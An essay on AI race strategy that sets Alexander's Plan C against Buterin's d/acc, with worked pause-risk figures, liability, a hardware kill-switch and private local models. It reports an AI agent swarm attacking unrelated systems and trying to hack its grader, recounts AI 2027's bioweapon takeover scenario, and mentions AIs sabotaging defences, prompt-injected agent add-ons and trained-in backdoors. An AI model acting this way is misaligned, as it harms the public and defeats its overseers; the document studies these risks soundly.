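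This is a little unfair to Alexander. His plan includes a pause that a nationalist would see no need for, and he would happily exchange the plan for a treaty. But rivals can't see his intentions. Until the pause begins, a company following Plan C buys the same chips and trains the same models as a company that only wants to win, and its rivals will react to those.

Buterin's moral test, taken from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, is that people should treat each other in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anybody. By this standard, a lead in AI is symmetric because it gives power to whoever holds it.

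Alexander could try to pass the test by stating his rule as "race if you are more careful than your rivals", which would do little harm if everyone obeyed it. But the rule people can follow is "race if you believe you are more careful", and that is easy to believe. Suppose two laboratories each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it builds superintelligence first and at 30 per cent if the other does. Each then has a good reason to race, although they can't both be right.

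Buterin argued that if several laboratories followed Plan C, each might see the others' decisions as dangerous, and the result would be an arms race. EconoTimes describes a harsher version of the plan, in which the leader also halts its rivals' work worldwide. The sequence above doesn't include that step, but a laboratory that suspected a competitor of planning it would have even more reason to hurry.

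He blamed both the crude plan and the refined one on a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who he said had moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, large-coalition thinkers look for rules that almost everybody could accept, as in the ideals of open-source software and of internet protocols that anyone may use without permission. Small-coalition thinkers ask which company, country or elite should be in control. They may intend to be generous afterwards, but Buterin pointed out that a national scheme for sharing AI's wealth could leave most people in other countries with no enforceable claim to it.

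Alexander can fairly answer that his first choice is a worldwide pause, which needs the largest coalition possible. Buterin's diagnosis applies only to his fallback. That still matters a good deal if Alexander is right that the world will probably get the fallback.

The two men also want opposite things from open-weight laboratories. Under Plan C, every good open model shortens the time careful companies have for safety work. Buterin sympathises with these laboratories, welcomes a smaller advantage for the closed ones, and thinks public weights give more people the tools to defend themselves. But if AI able to destroy the world is close, shrinking the leader's advantage without slowing anybody down may only tighten the race to build it.

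### Ukraine, disarmament and the militias

Alexander replied to Buterin on X. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes the part of the reply where Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He also wrote that he had never suggested pressing the better side to surrender as the next step when bargaining fails.

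Alexander offered four comparisons:

- He thinks both American parties lie constantly and include many bad people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out.
- He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but doesn't think any country should disarm alone while its enemies stay armed.
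- He hates Twitter, but he stays on it, because bad people would dominate it if the honest ones left.

He conceded that none of these was perfect.

Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied with comparisons in which the better side is building the same deadly thing as the worse one. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens also arms itself, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stops the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country races to build enough of them to threaten everybody, and another races to build them sooner so that it can disarm its rival. His last comparison is close to a literal description of an AI company.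 A company that worked on AI safety is now building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than the competition. Pace asks whether an employee should stay.

Pace has found the weak point in Alexander's list. A careful AI company could cause the catastrophe it wants to prevent, whereas a vote for the Democrats doesn't risk destroying the country in the way that a Republican victory might, and a Ukrainian soldier isn't building a bomb that could kill the Ukrainians. Nuclear disarmament is a closer comparison, but a country that disarms loses the weapons that deter attack, while a company that pauses keeps every model it has already built.

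Pace's comparisons also have a weakness. The first two put the reader in the place of a government strong enough to punish both sides, but no authority has that power over all the world's AI companies. If one did, Plan A would be easy. Governments might use his reasoning to treat every company under their control alike, but it gives less guidance to an employee who expects the worse company to escape punishment.

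### Pausing first, and resuming if nobody follows

Alexander and Pace both wrote as if a company must either race or stop for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), by Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects that this leaves out the best version of a unilateral pause. In that version, a leading company would announce that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also its small-scale research on capabilities. It would move the staff involved to alignment and to its products instead of dismissing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

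The company could define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It would then invite other companies and countries to improve the definition. This would address much of Alexander's worry, because the company would keep its safety researchers, continue to earn money, and have a plan for what to do if the race continues.

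Alexander's case partly assumes that a conditional promise is easier to get from a company than an unconditional one. Irving replies that this isn't necessarily so, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do. For example, a rival might say it has paused but keep buying chips, leaving it unclear whether it has followed the company's pause.

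Mowshowitz accepts more of *Against SURA* than the title of his reply suggests. He says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so the fallback matters. He is also very uncertain whether alignment would succeed under Plan C. But he denies that helping one plan usually means harming the other. He grants that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he isn't sure. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

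### An example with two laboratories

The disagreement is partly about quantities, and invented numbers can show which ones matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful laboratory builds superintelligence first, and 30 per cent if a less careful rival does. If they race and each has an even chance of winning, the total risk is 20 per cent.

If the careful laboratory stops alone, the rival is certain to win, which by itself would raise the risk to 30 per cent. But a rival with nobody close behind can take more time. Suppose this lowers the risk to 24 per cent. If both pause long enough to do serious safety work, the risk is 5 per cent. Under Irving's condition, a careful laboratory that finds only it has paused resumes training, having lost some ground. If its chance of winning has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent, the risk is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 30, or 21 per cent.

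| Careful laboratory | Rival | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 20% |
| Pauses for good | Races | 24% |
| Pauses, then resumes | Races | 21% |
| Pauses | Pauses | 5% |

If the rival follows with probability *p*, an unconditional pause gives a total risk of 5*p* + 24(1 − *p*) = 24 − 19*p* per cent. This is below the 20 per cent risk of an ordinary race when *p* is more than 4/19, or about 21 per cent. With Irving's condition, the total risk is 21 − 16*p* per cent, so pausing is safer than racing when *p* is more than 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

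The condition may also change *p* itself. A rival gains less by ignoring Irving's pause than by ignoring a permanent one, because the company that paused will soon be competing again.

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions, as the following changes show. Each row alters one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | *p* needed, permanent pause | *p* needed, Irving's pause |
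|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| A long wait cuts the careful laboratory's chance of winning to 35% | 21% | 17% |
| Having paused alone, it fails to resume half the time | 21% | 14% |
| A joint pause lowers the risk only to 15% | 44% | 17% |

If rivals are only weeks behind, a company that takes three months to decide whether anyone has followed its pause may lose its lead. A pause is also less likely to help when there are more rivals. If three rivals decide independently, and there is no benefit unless all of them pause, each must be about 60 per cent likely to follow before a permanent pause helps, or about 40 per cent under Irving's condition. In practice companies watch each other, so after one follows, the next is probably more likely to.

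In the same example, if all the careful people resign, as Alexander fears, and their laboratory becomes as reckless as its rival without slowing down, the risk rises to 30 per cent whoever wins. The resignations would then need a 40 per cent chance of bringing about a joint pause to be worthwhile. Whether one person's resignation does more to raise the risk or to bring about a pause probably depends on their job. A laboratory doesn't lose much safety when someone who makes models more capable leaves.

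Everything so far assumes that the careful laboratory is three times safer. If the risk were instead 20 per cent whichever laboratory won, a pause by one would still make the other less hurried and cut the risk by six points, to 14 per cent, even if the other never paused. So Alexander must show that the difference in care between companies outweighs the harm they do by hurrying each other. Buterin's point about sincere people on both sides is relevant here, because a laboratory's own estimate of how careful it is deserves little trust.

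### Would a rival follow?

The companies' conduct since September gives some idea of how large *p* might be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

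He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on their speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Such evaluators could also provide the evidence Irving's condition requires, since someone inside a rival's offices can see whether training has stopped.

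Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him, but they gave up little by doing so. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected to who was calling for restraint. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf didn't think the industry should police itself.

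Amodei does not describe his own strategy as Plan C. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors copy to attract staff and customers, and denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admitted that setting an example works better for the leader and that being ahead also accelerates the field, which is close to what critics of Plan C say about racing. He nevertheless called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

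Anthropic has taken some small steps on its own. It will try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI research, and it delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the later training run delays it by only two or three days, because other research continued. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's model estimates would delay full automation by about two months, with wide uncertainty. These steps are far smaller than the pause Irving describes, but Anthropic gives up little by taking them and can learn whether anyone copies them.

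People who agree on much else disagree about whether one country should pause before the others. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China, but that he warned against the United States delaying alone. His position is close to Alexander's Plan A. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland is in effect applying Irving's condition to a country.

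Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states. In the example, a rival that believed the numbers and cared mainly about survival would agree, since a 5 per cent risk is far better than 24 per cent. It would refuse if it valued winning enough to accept the extra risk, or if it thought it was the careful one. China's leaders may well think China is the careful one, and an American pause would have to last long enough for them to reconsider.

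## Putting defensive technology first, and slowing AI directly

A pause does little good unless rivals also pause. Buterin's programme, d/acc, depends less on rivals, since anyone can start building a better air filter or a safer operating system today. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he responded to the objection that building such technology might not be enough, and described two ways of slowing AI directly.

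### Why defence

The "d" stands for several words, including defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The last refers to differential technology development, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin took this idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and put more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

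Buterin starts from the claim that some technologies make it easier to attack people, meaning to do anything against their interests that they feel they must react to. Others make it easier to defend, and the best of them work without a large central authority. Where defence is easy, fewer people die and less effort goes into conflict. Buterin thinks government is also freer there, and he contrasts mountains with steppe, which is harder to defend. His example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and voters decide major questions by referendum. Afghanistan has mountains too, so geography can't explain much by itself.

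His everyday examples are more convincing. If computers are hard to break into, police have less reason to invade people's privacy to find every hacker. If vaccines arrive quickly, there is less pressure to punish people for spreading disease. People will accept a good deal of coercion when they are frightened, and they have less reason to accept it when they are protected.

The sequel explains why Buterin wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together. If technology spreads without favouring defence, attackers remain strong, and sooner or later somebody will offer protection and stay in charge permanently. If a central authority provides the defence, that authority may itself be the danger. His extreme example is a hypothetical world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. People who try to hold technology back altogether lose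 out to whoever cheats.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin first separates defence in the world of atoms from defence in the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, into large physical things and biology. He divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, using "cyber defence" when agreement is easy and "information defence" when it is hard.

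Buterin thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure as a large-scale defence, compared with more obvious ones such as missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation, so tools that let a town manage without distant suppliers could save many lives. He praised Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, though it is an awkward example because one company controls it and can switch it off.

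For biological defence, Buterin wants indoor air cleaned with filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps, which work even against germs that nobody has identified. Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021, funds such work on condition that the results are open source.

Buterin estimated the effect of these defenses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a stronger immune response by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would barely stop measles. Buterin gave a range of 10 to 20 for the combined factor, and at 10 measles would keep spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures don't overlap and that nearly everyone adopts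 them. Influenza spreads much less easily, so a far smaller reduction would stop it.

Cyber defence includes phones with separate security chips, browsers that keep web applications away from the user's files, and zero-knowledge proofs of facts such as citizenship. As evidence that strong security is possible, Buterin pointed out that anyone who could break into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it had remained safe for over a decade. The same may not be true of hospital networks, which are much more complex than wallets.

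His favourite information defence is Community Notes, the system on X in which users attach corrections to other people's posts. Its algorithm favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve, rather than simply the most popular ones, so a large faction can't easily use the system against a small one.

### Deciding what qualifies

Buterin offers no formula for sorting technologies into offensive and defensive, and accepts that some will be both. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral.

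In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) expects sorting technologies into offensive and defensive to be very tricky, since most have both uses. It isn't enough to ask whether a technology's owner can use it to kill people or to save them, because a country can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology is in, though even this fails with misinformation, which people often spread because they sincerely believe they are helping.

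A more practical test is whether people would be safer if everybody, including attackers, had the technology. They would be with clean indoor air, but not with a machine that could make any virus. This test is close to Buterin's aim of building tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". His concern for decentralisation also raises the question of whether one organisation could end the protection by withdrawing it, which is possible with Starlink but not with clean indoor air.

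### A hard case: finding flaws in software

An AI that automatically finds security flaws in a program gives the same list to anyone who runs it. Developers can use that list to fix the flaws, and criminals can use it to break in.

Buterin thinks defenders win in the end. If only attackers have a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws, they will find plenty. But if such tools are openly available, the developer can run one on every new version before releasing it, and an attacker who tries the same tool afterwards finds nothing.

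Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would let an attacker in, and a tool finds 95 of them. If the developer uses the tool first and fixes the flaws it finds, an attacker with the same tool won't find any of the remaining five. An attacker with a better tool might find four of them, and needs only one to get in. If the attacker gets the original tool a week before the developer does, all 95 flaws are open to attack. So the same tool can favour either side, depending on who has it first and whose version is better.

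Repairs also have to reach the devices that need them, but some manufacturers no longer update old ones, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Rushing repairs can cause problems too. Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, noted another rise in cyber incidents in November. Most came with assurances that there had been no attack and that something else, such as rushed patching, had crashed the system. He was plainly sceptical of these.

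Buterin concedes that flaws will survive in software where the hard part is working out what people want it to do, and in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than security. He says neither describes the systems that keep people alive. That seems hasty, because deciding who may open which patient's record is also a question about what people want, and hospitals get it wrong. He supports his view with a trend line of falling error rates drawn from an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence, and he acknowledges being more optimistic than most very capable people in the field.

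His better argument is that an AI too weak to help write secure code is hardly the superintelligence people fear. This is persuasive for new code written with the best tools. In the meantime, somebody must give defenders those tools first, for instance by letting the maintainers of important software use them some months before everyone else. But then a company or government would decide who counts as a defender, and this is the kind of central authority Buterin hoped to avoid.

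### Can defence keep up?

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him his programme would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that.

In July 2025, Buterin responded to *AI 2027*. The scenario's worse ending has an AI called Consensus-1 release a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, then trigger them with a chemical spray, killing almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though doctors in the same scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

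Buterin argued that the defence wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even in part. He said this depended on no single AI controlling all the local authorities responsible for physical security, being able to hack everyone's defences at once, or being able to persuade people to stop defending themselves. He proposed that people guard against persuasion by having their own AI, running on their own device and loyal to them, examine what the stronger AI tells them.

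Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied to Buterin on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that it was dangerous to assume the only way forward was to build one dominant AI and hope it was aligned. But he objected that in the worse ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. He also feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that the defences in it would come too late.

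Abram Demski added in the same discussion that AIs would be inventing these defences. If the best AIs were allied against humanity, they could fail to produce the important ones, or produce bad versions. Tom Davidson thought this would be risky for them, because a company could separately ask its AI and a group of human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would be enough. He argued that OpenAI could be doing much more to prevent a concentration of power, and that hardly anyone treats its failure to do so as proof of bad intent.

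Davidson also pointed out that an AI takeover would itself need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so defenders six months behind might still be in time.

Loyalty seems a harder problem than delay, because a second AI with the same fault as the first is no help. It affects information defence most and lamps and filters least. People can test an air filter without trusting the AI that designed it, but a personal assistant that warns against manipulation is useless, or worse, if people can't trust it.

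Buterin's hope for a balance between AIs also fits poorly with his doubt in 2023 that a world of many competing superintelligent AIs would stay balanced. Ethereum's developers had needed deliberate effort to cut the share of the network that relied on one program from over 70 per cent to under 45, and an AI that improved itself could pull ahead far faster than any such program. Nielsen agreed, since information businesses tend to have one big winner. By 2025 Buterin described the leading AI's advantage as "a knob" that people could adjust. Adjusting it would probably require slowing the leader as well as helping the followers.

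### Spreading the tools

Helping those behind the leader puts powerful technology into more hands, some of them hostile. Buterin replies that defence becomes unrealistic when one party gets far ahead of the rest. He adds that accelerating the most advanced AI isn't good merely because someone does it in the open. Mowshowitz instead takes December's warnings about encryption as a reason to be glad that closed American models have a large lead.

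Who is right may depend on how quickly the protection can spread. A software fix is easy to copy, while people have to install ventilation one building at a time. Publishing a tool that finds software flaws is therefore easier to justify than publishing one that designs biological viruses, even if both would help researchers.

Nielsen mainly worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once people knew how. If any exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is to remain ignorant of them. In that case, d/acc is a good start but leaves the central problem unsolved. Buterin offers no defence against a recipe that nobody has yet imagined. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt every wolf, partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo would also choose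 armour where it works, but he replied that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because body armour for everybody isn't feasible.

Nielsen also asked who would pay for safety. It benefits people who haven't paid for it, so markets supply too little. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if their profits had been ten times larger. Buterin has since worked on new ways to fund open projects that have no business model, and has also proposed making poor security expensive.

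### Legal liability

In the sequel, Buterin asked what regulation he would support if AI were very risky and perhaps five years away. He was wary of rules that would quickly become outdated. SB-1047, a failed California bill that he had defended against some of its critics, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, counting only the final training run.

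Liability, the duty to pay for damage one causes, doesn't depend on any such threshold. Buterin would first make users liable, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay would want tools that closely follow their intentions, which he compared to "mecha suits for the human mind", and would be wary of AIs that act alone for long periods.

But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a small firm worth $1 million runs an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000. The firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. A company worth several billion dollars would have an expected loss of the full $100,000.

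For this reason Buterin also considered liability for deployers, who offer an AI as a service, and developers, who build it. Both kinds work less well for open-weight models, because a user who runs one at home has no deployer, and the developer can't control what others do to the model after its release. Buterin accepted this, and thought the law could reasonably impose a sort of tax on control, requiring people who keep control of what they build to use some of it for the public's purposes.

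His most original suggestion was to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI took over a university's poorly protected computers and used them to attack a power station, the university would have to pay for part of the damage. Owners of laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to improve security, and security companies would have more customers. This partly answers Nielsen's question about markets, but it is harsh because it would punish some victims who did nothing unusual. Buterin also warned against putting liability everywhere, since the fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

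Courts act after damage is done, so they can't fine anyone if a catastrophe destroys the courts too. They also have little power over armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

### The soft pause

Buterin wants the world to be able to impose a "soft pause" if liability proves too weak, cutting available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

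Buterin wants everyone to stop together. In 2023 he ran nine polls across three online platforms, asking whether people would prefer one group to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or a ten-year delay for all. The delay won every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen noted that people who follow the co-founder of a decentralised currency could be expected to dislike monopolies.

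One way to carry out a pause would be to register AI hardware and verify where it is, so that governments could order it switched off. Buterin's more advanced version builds the switch into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into all industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a permission to run. At least one of them must have no military ties.
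3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If any is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The permission contains no device number, so one that works on any machine works on every machine.

The last step is meant to prevent favouritism, but the three bodies could still sign the permission, send it secretly to a friendly army and tell everyone else they had refused. Buterin suggests, as an option, that chips also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain. Anyone can read a public blockchain, so once the army's machines could run, all the others could too. The blockchain plays a small but useful part here, though another public record would work equally well if chips could check it and nobody could show different versions to different people.

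For this to work, engineers would first need to design a chip lock that holds even when a government has the chip in its own workshop. Somebody would also have to count the world's chips and inspect for unlocked ones. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a RAND paper that urges the United States to invest in some of this, including visibility into computing power and technology for verifying agreements. Kokotajlo's own later plan, as Lawfare describes it, relies more on the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research.

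Existing chips, which lack the lock, are another difficulty. Even if every new industrial chip had it from tomorrow, locked chips would take about two and a half years to make up 90 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power, and five years to make up 99 per cent. This assumes that the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that sales are growing. Scrapping old chips would shorten the wait, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the switch would still arrive after the moment for which Buterin wants it.

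The countries that make and buy the chips would also have to agree. Noah Weinberger, a politics student who joined the discussion of Buterin's response, pointed out that the United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions. He thought a binding treaty was far off.

Buterin's rule requiring all three signatures would make the system easy to stop but rather fragile. If each body had one chance in 1,000 of missing its signature in any week, through a strike or a computer failure, the chance of an accidental worldwide shutdown within a year would be about 14 per cent. A government that captured a single body could also threaten to switch off everyone's AI. If any two signatures were enough, the chance of an accidental shutdown would fall to about one in 6,000. But two bodies would then have to withhold their signatures to stop AI deliberately, and a government could block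 the pause by pressuring two of the three to sign.

Buterin expects military agencies to push hard for exemptions from a pause, and fears that leaving only armies to develop AI might increase the risk. Putting the same lock on every chip would make exemptions harder to grant, but a state could still secretly make chips without the lock.

The pause would also hold back useful work. It would apply to all machines, including those used to repair software or design vaccines, so the people preparing the world's defences would have to manage with between 1 and 10 per cent of its computing power. Better software could also gradually offset the pause. If the computing power needed to reach a given test score kept falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch estimates, that would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 11 months and a 99 per cent cut in about 22. It would probably take longer, because researchers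 need computing power to find the improvements. Buterin called both the pause and liability temporary stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

According to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026), Buterin opposed Senator Sanders's proposed halt to AI data centres in March, and again preferred control over 90 to 99 per cent of computing power. By November he was more willing to slow the construction of data centres as well.

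### A model split between countries

Another proposal, in the November 2026 essay, would share control of a single model instead of the world's chips. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a "transparent sandbox" in which a model's weights are physically divided among several jurisdictions. A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software, and "transparent" suggests outsiders could see what the model was doing in it.

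Buterin promised at the start of the essay to consider how he would pursue AI safety if he took superintelligence more seriously and opposed open weights more strongly, but kept the same moral principles. The sandbox looks like his answer. If so, he is offering it to people who find open weights too dangerous, and he might still prefer open weights himself.

The simplest way to split a language model would be by its layers, which process text in sequence, each passing its results to the next. One country could hold the first third of the layers, a second country the middle third and a third country the rest. No country could then run the model alone, and a thief or a coup in one country would get only part of it. Each country could also stop the model by disconnecting its share. This would guard against a company or government seizing the model for itself, but it wouldn't improve the model's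 aims or help if all the holders agreed to misuse it.

The distance between the sites would make the model slow. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the three sites were 10,000 kilometres apart, a signal would need 0.15 seconds to go round all of them, and it would have to make that trip for every fragment of text the model produced. This would add two and a half minutes to an answer of 1,000 fragments, and more than four hours to a long piece of reasoning with 100,000. Engineers could serve many users at once, and could reduce the delay by guessing several fragments ahead. Placing the sites 1,000 kilometres apart would cut the delay to a tenth, but neighbouring countries are more likely to be allies, who might agree to misuse the model together.

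There are security risks too. If a country lost or destroyed its share, the model would stop working for everyone unless there were backups, and each backup could also be stolen. A holder with two-thirds of the layers could probably train replacements for the rest at much less than the cost of a new model. Outsiders who could see enough of the model's answers could also imitate it by distillation.

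The hardest part may be training the model. If one company trains it and then sends out the pieces, the other holders have to trust that the company kept no copy. To avoid this, the countries could train the model in pieces from the start, but training requires sending far more data between sites than answering questions does, and a rival with everything in one building would probably finish sooner.

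## Private use of AI models

Private access to AI models, the first of Buterin's four February proposals, mostly requires software. By contrast, a soft pause requires the agreement of governments, and a model split between countries requires a treaty.

### What a provider learns

A person who uses a hosted model usually signs up with an email address and pays by card, so the provider knows who is asking. Each request also gives the provider its text, its time and the internet address it came from. An AI agent creates more records than a chatbot because it also searches, buys things and calls other programs. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Loeb & Loeb based on a talk to the Ethereum Foundation, treats it as inevitable that somebody will subpoena or sell these records.

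Deleting a chat doesn't always erase it. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have erased, according to Loeb & Loeb. The order covered chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary, including those of people who had no part in the lawsuit.

Anonymous payment can hide a user's identity from an AI provider, but it doesn't hide their prompts. Secure hardware and encryption can hide the prompts, even from a provider that knows who the user is. Running a model on the user's own computer can keep both private.

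### Local models

The main obstacle to running a model at home is memory. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits per parameter, which leaves some room on a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB. A model with 122 billion parameters needs 61 GB.

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) tried two sizes of model from the Chinese Qwen family on machines he could keep at home. He measured their speed in tokens per second, where a token is the fragment of text a model produces at each step.

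| Machine | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 GPU, 24 GB | 90 | does not fit |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro, 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to use, so the larger model was too slow for him on every machine. An ordinary laptop is far slower. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter on a laptop with 30 GB of memory and no separate GPU. The model didn't fit in memory, and a 128-token reply took close to an hour. At 90 tokens a second, Buterin's best laptop would produce that many in about a second and a half.

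Buterin's 35-billion-parameter model wrote a flashcard application and a game of Snake at the first attempt. But it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. It also failed at some specialised cryptographic code even after repeated requests for corrections, so he eventually gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it at the first attempt. He concluded that laptops can already transcribe, summarise, translate and check grammar well, but that local AI is far from good enough for much of his programming and intellectual work.

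Those tests date from April, and both small and hosted models have presumably improved since. In December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed ones, but the hardware to run such models can be too expensive for a household. Merbaum and colleagues cite an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the hardware to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model released earlier in 2026. As long as bigger machines produce better answers, people with laptops will sometimes want to rent one. Buterin suggests that people who can't afford a powerful laptop buy a machine with friends and connect to it remotely, though they would have to trust those friends.

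A local model can still leak private data. Its web searches reveal its queries to the search engine, and hidden instructions on a malicious page may cause it to send private files to a stranger. Buterin cites security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15 per cent of the add-ons they examined for OpenClaw, a popular agent program. He therefore runs his models in a sandbox that gives them access only to the files he has chosen, and keeps a copy of Wikipedia on his own disk to cut down on searches. The program that connects the model to his email and Signal accounts lets it read messages and write to him, but it needs his approval to write to anyone else. These measures don't rule out a hidden fault that the model's maker may have trained into the weights. Buterin warned readers not to copy his set-up and assume it was secure.

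### Paying without an account

For jobs a laptop can't do, *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, describes a way to pay for a hosted model without revealing who is paying or that two requests came from the same customer. Crapis leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s ZK API Proposal Aims to Make Ethereum the Home for AI*.

Suppose a customer called Ana wants to use it.

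1. Her software picks a secret number, *k*, and computes its hash, a fingerprint that is easy to make from *k* but practically impossible to turn back into it. She pays $100 in USDC, a digital dollar, into a smart contract, which adds the hash to a public list of depositors.
2. Her first request uses ticket 0, her second uses ticket 1, and so on. Each ticket reserves the most that a request could cost, say $5.
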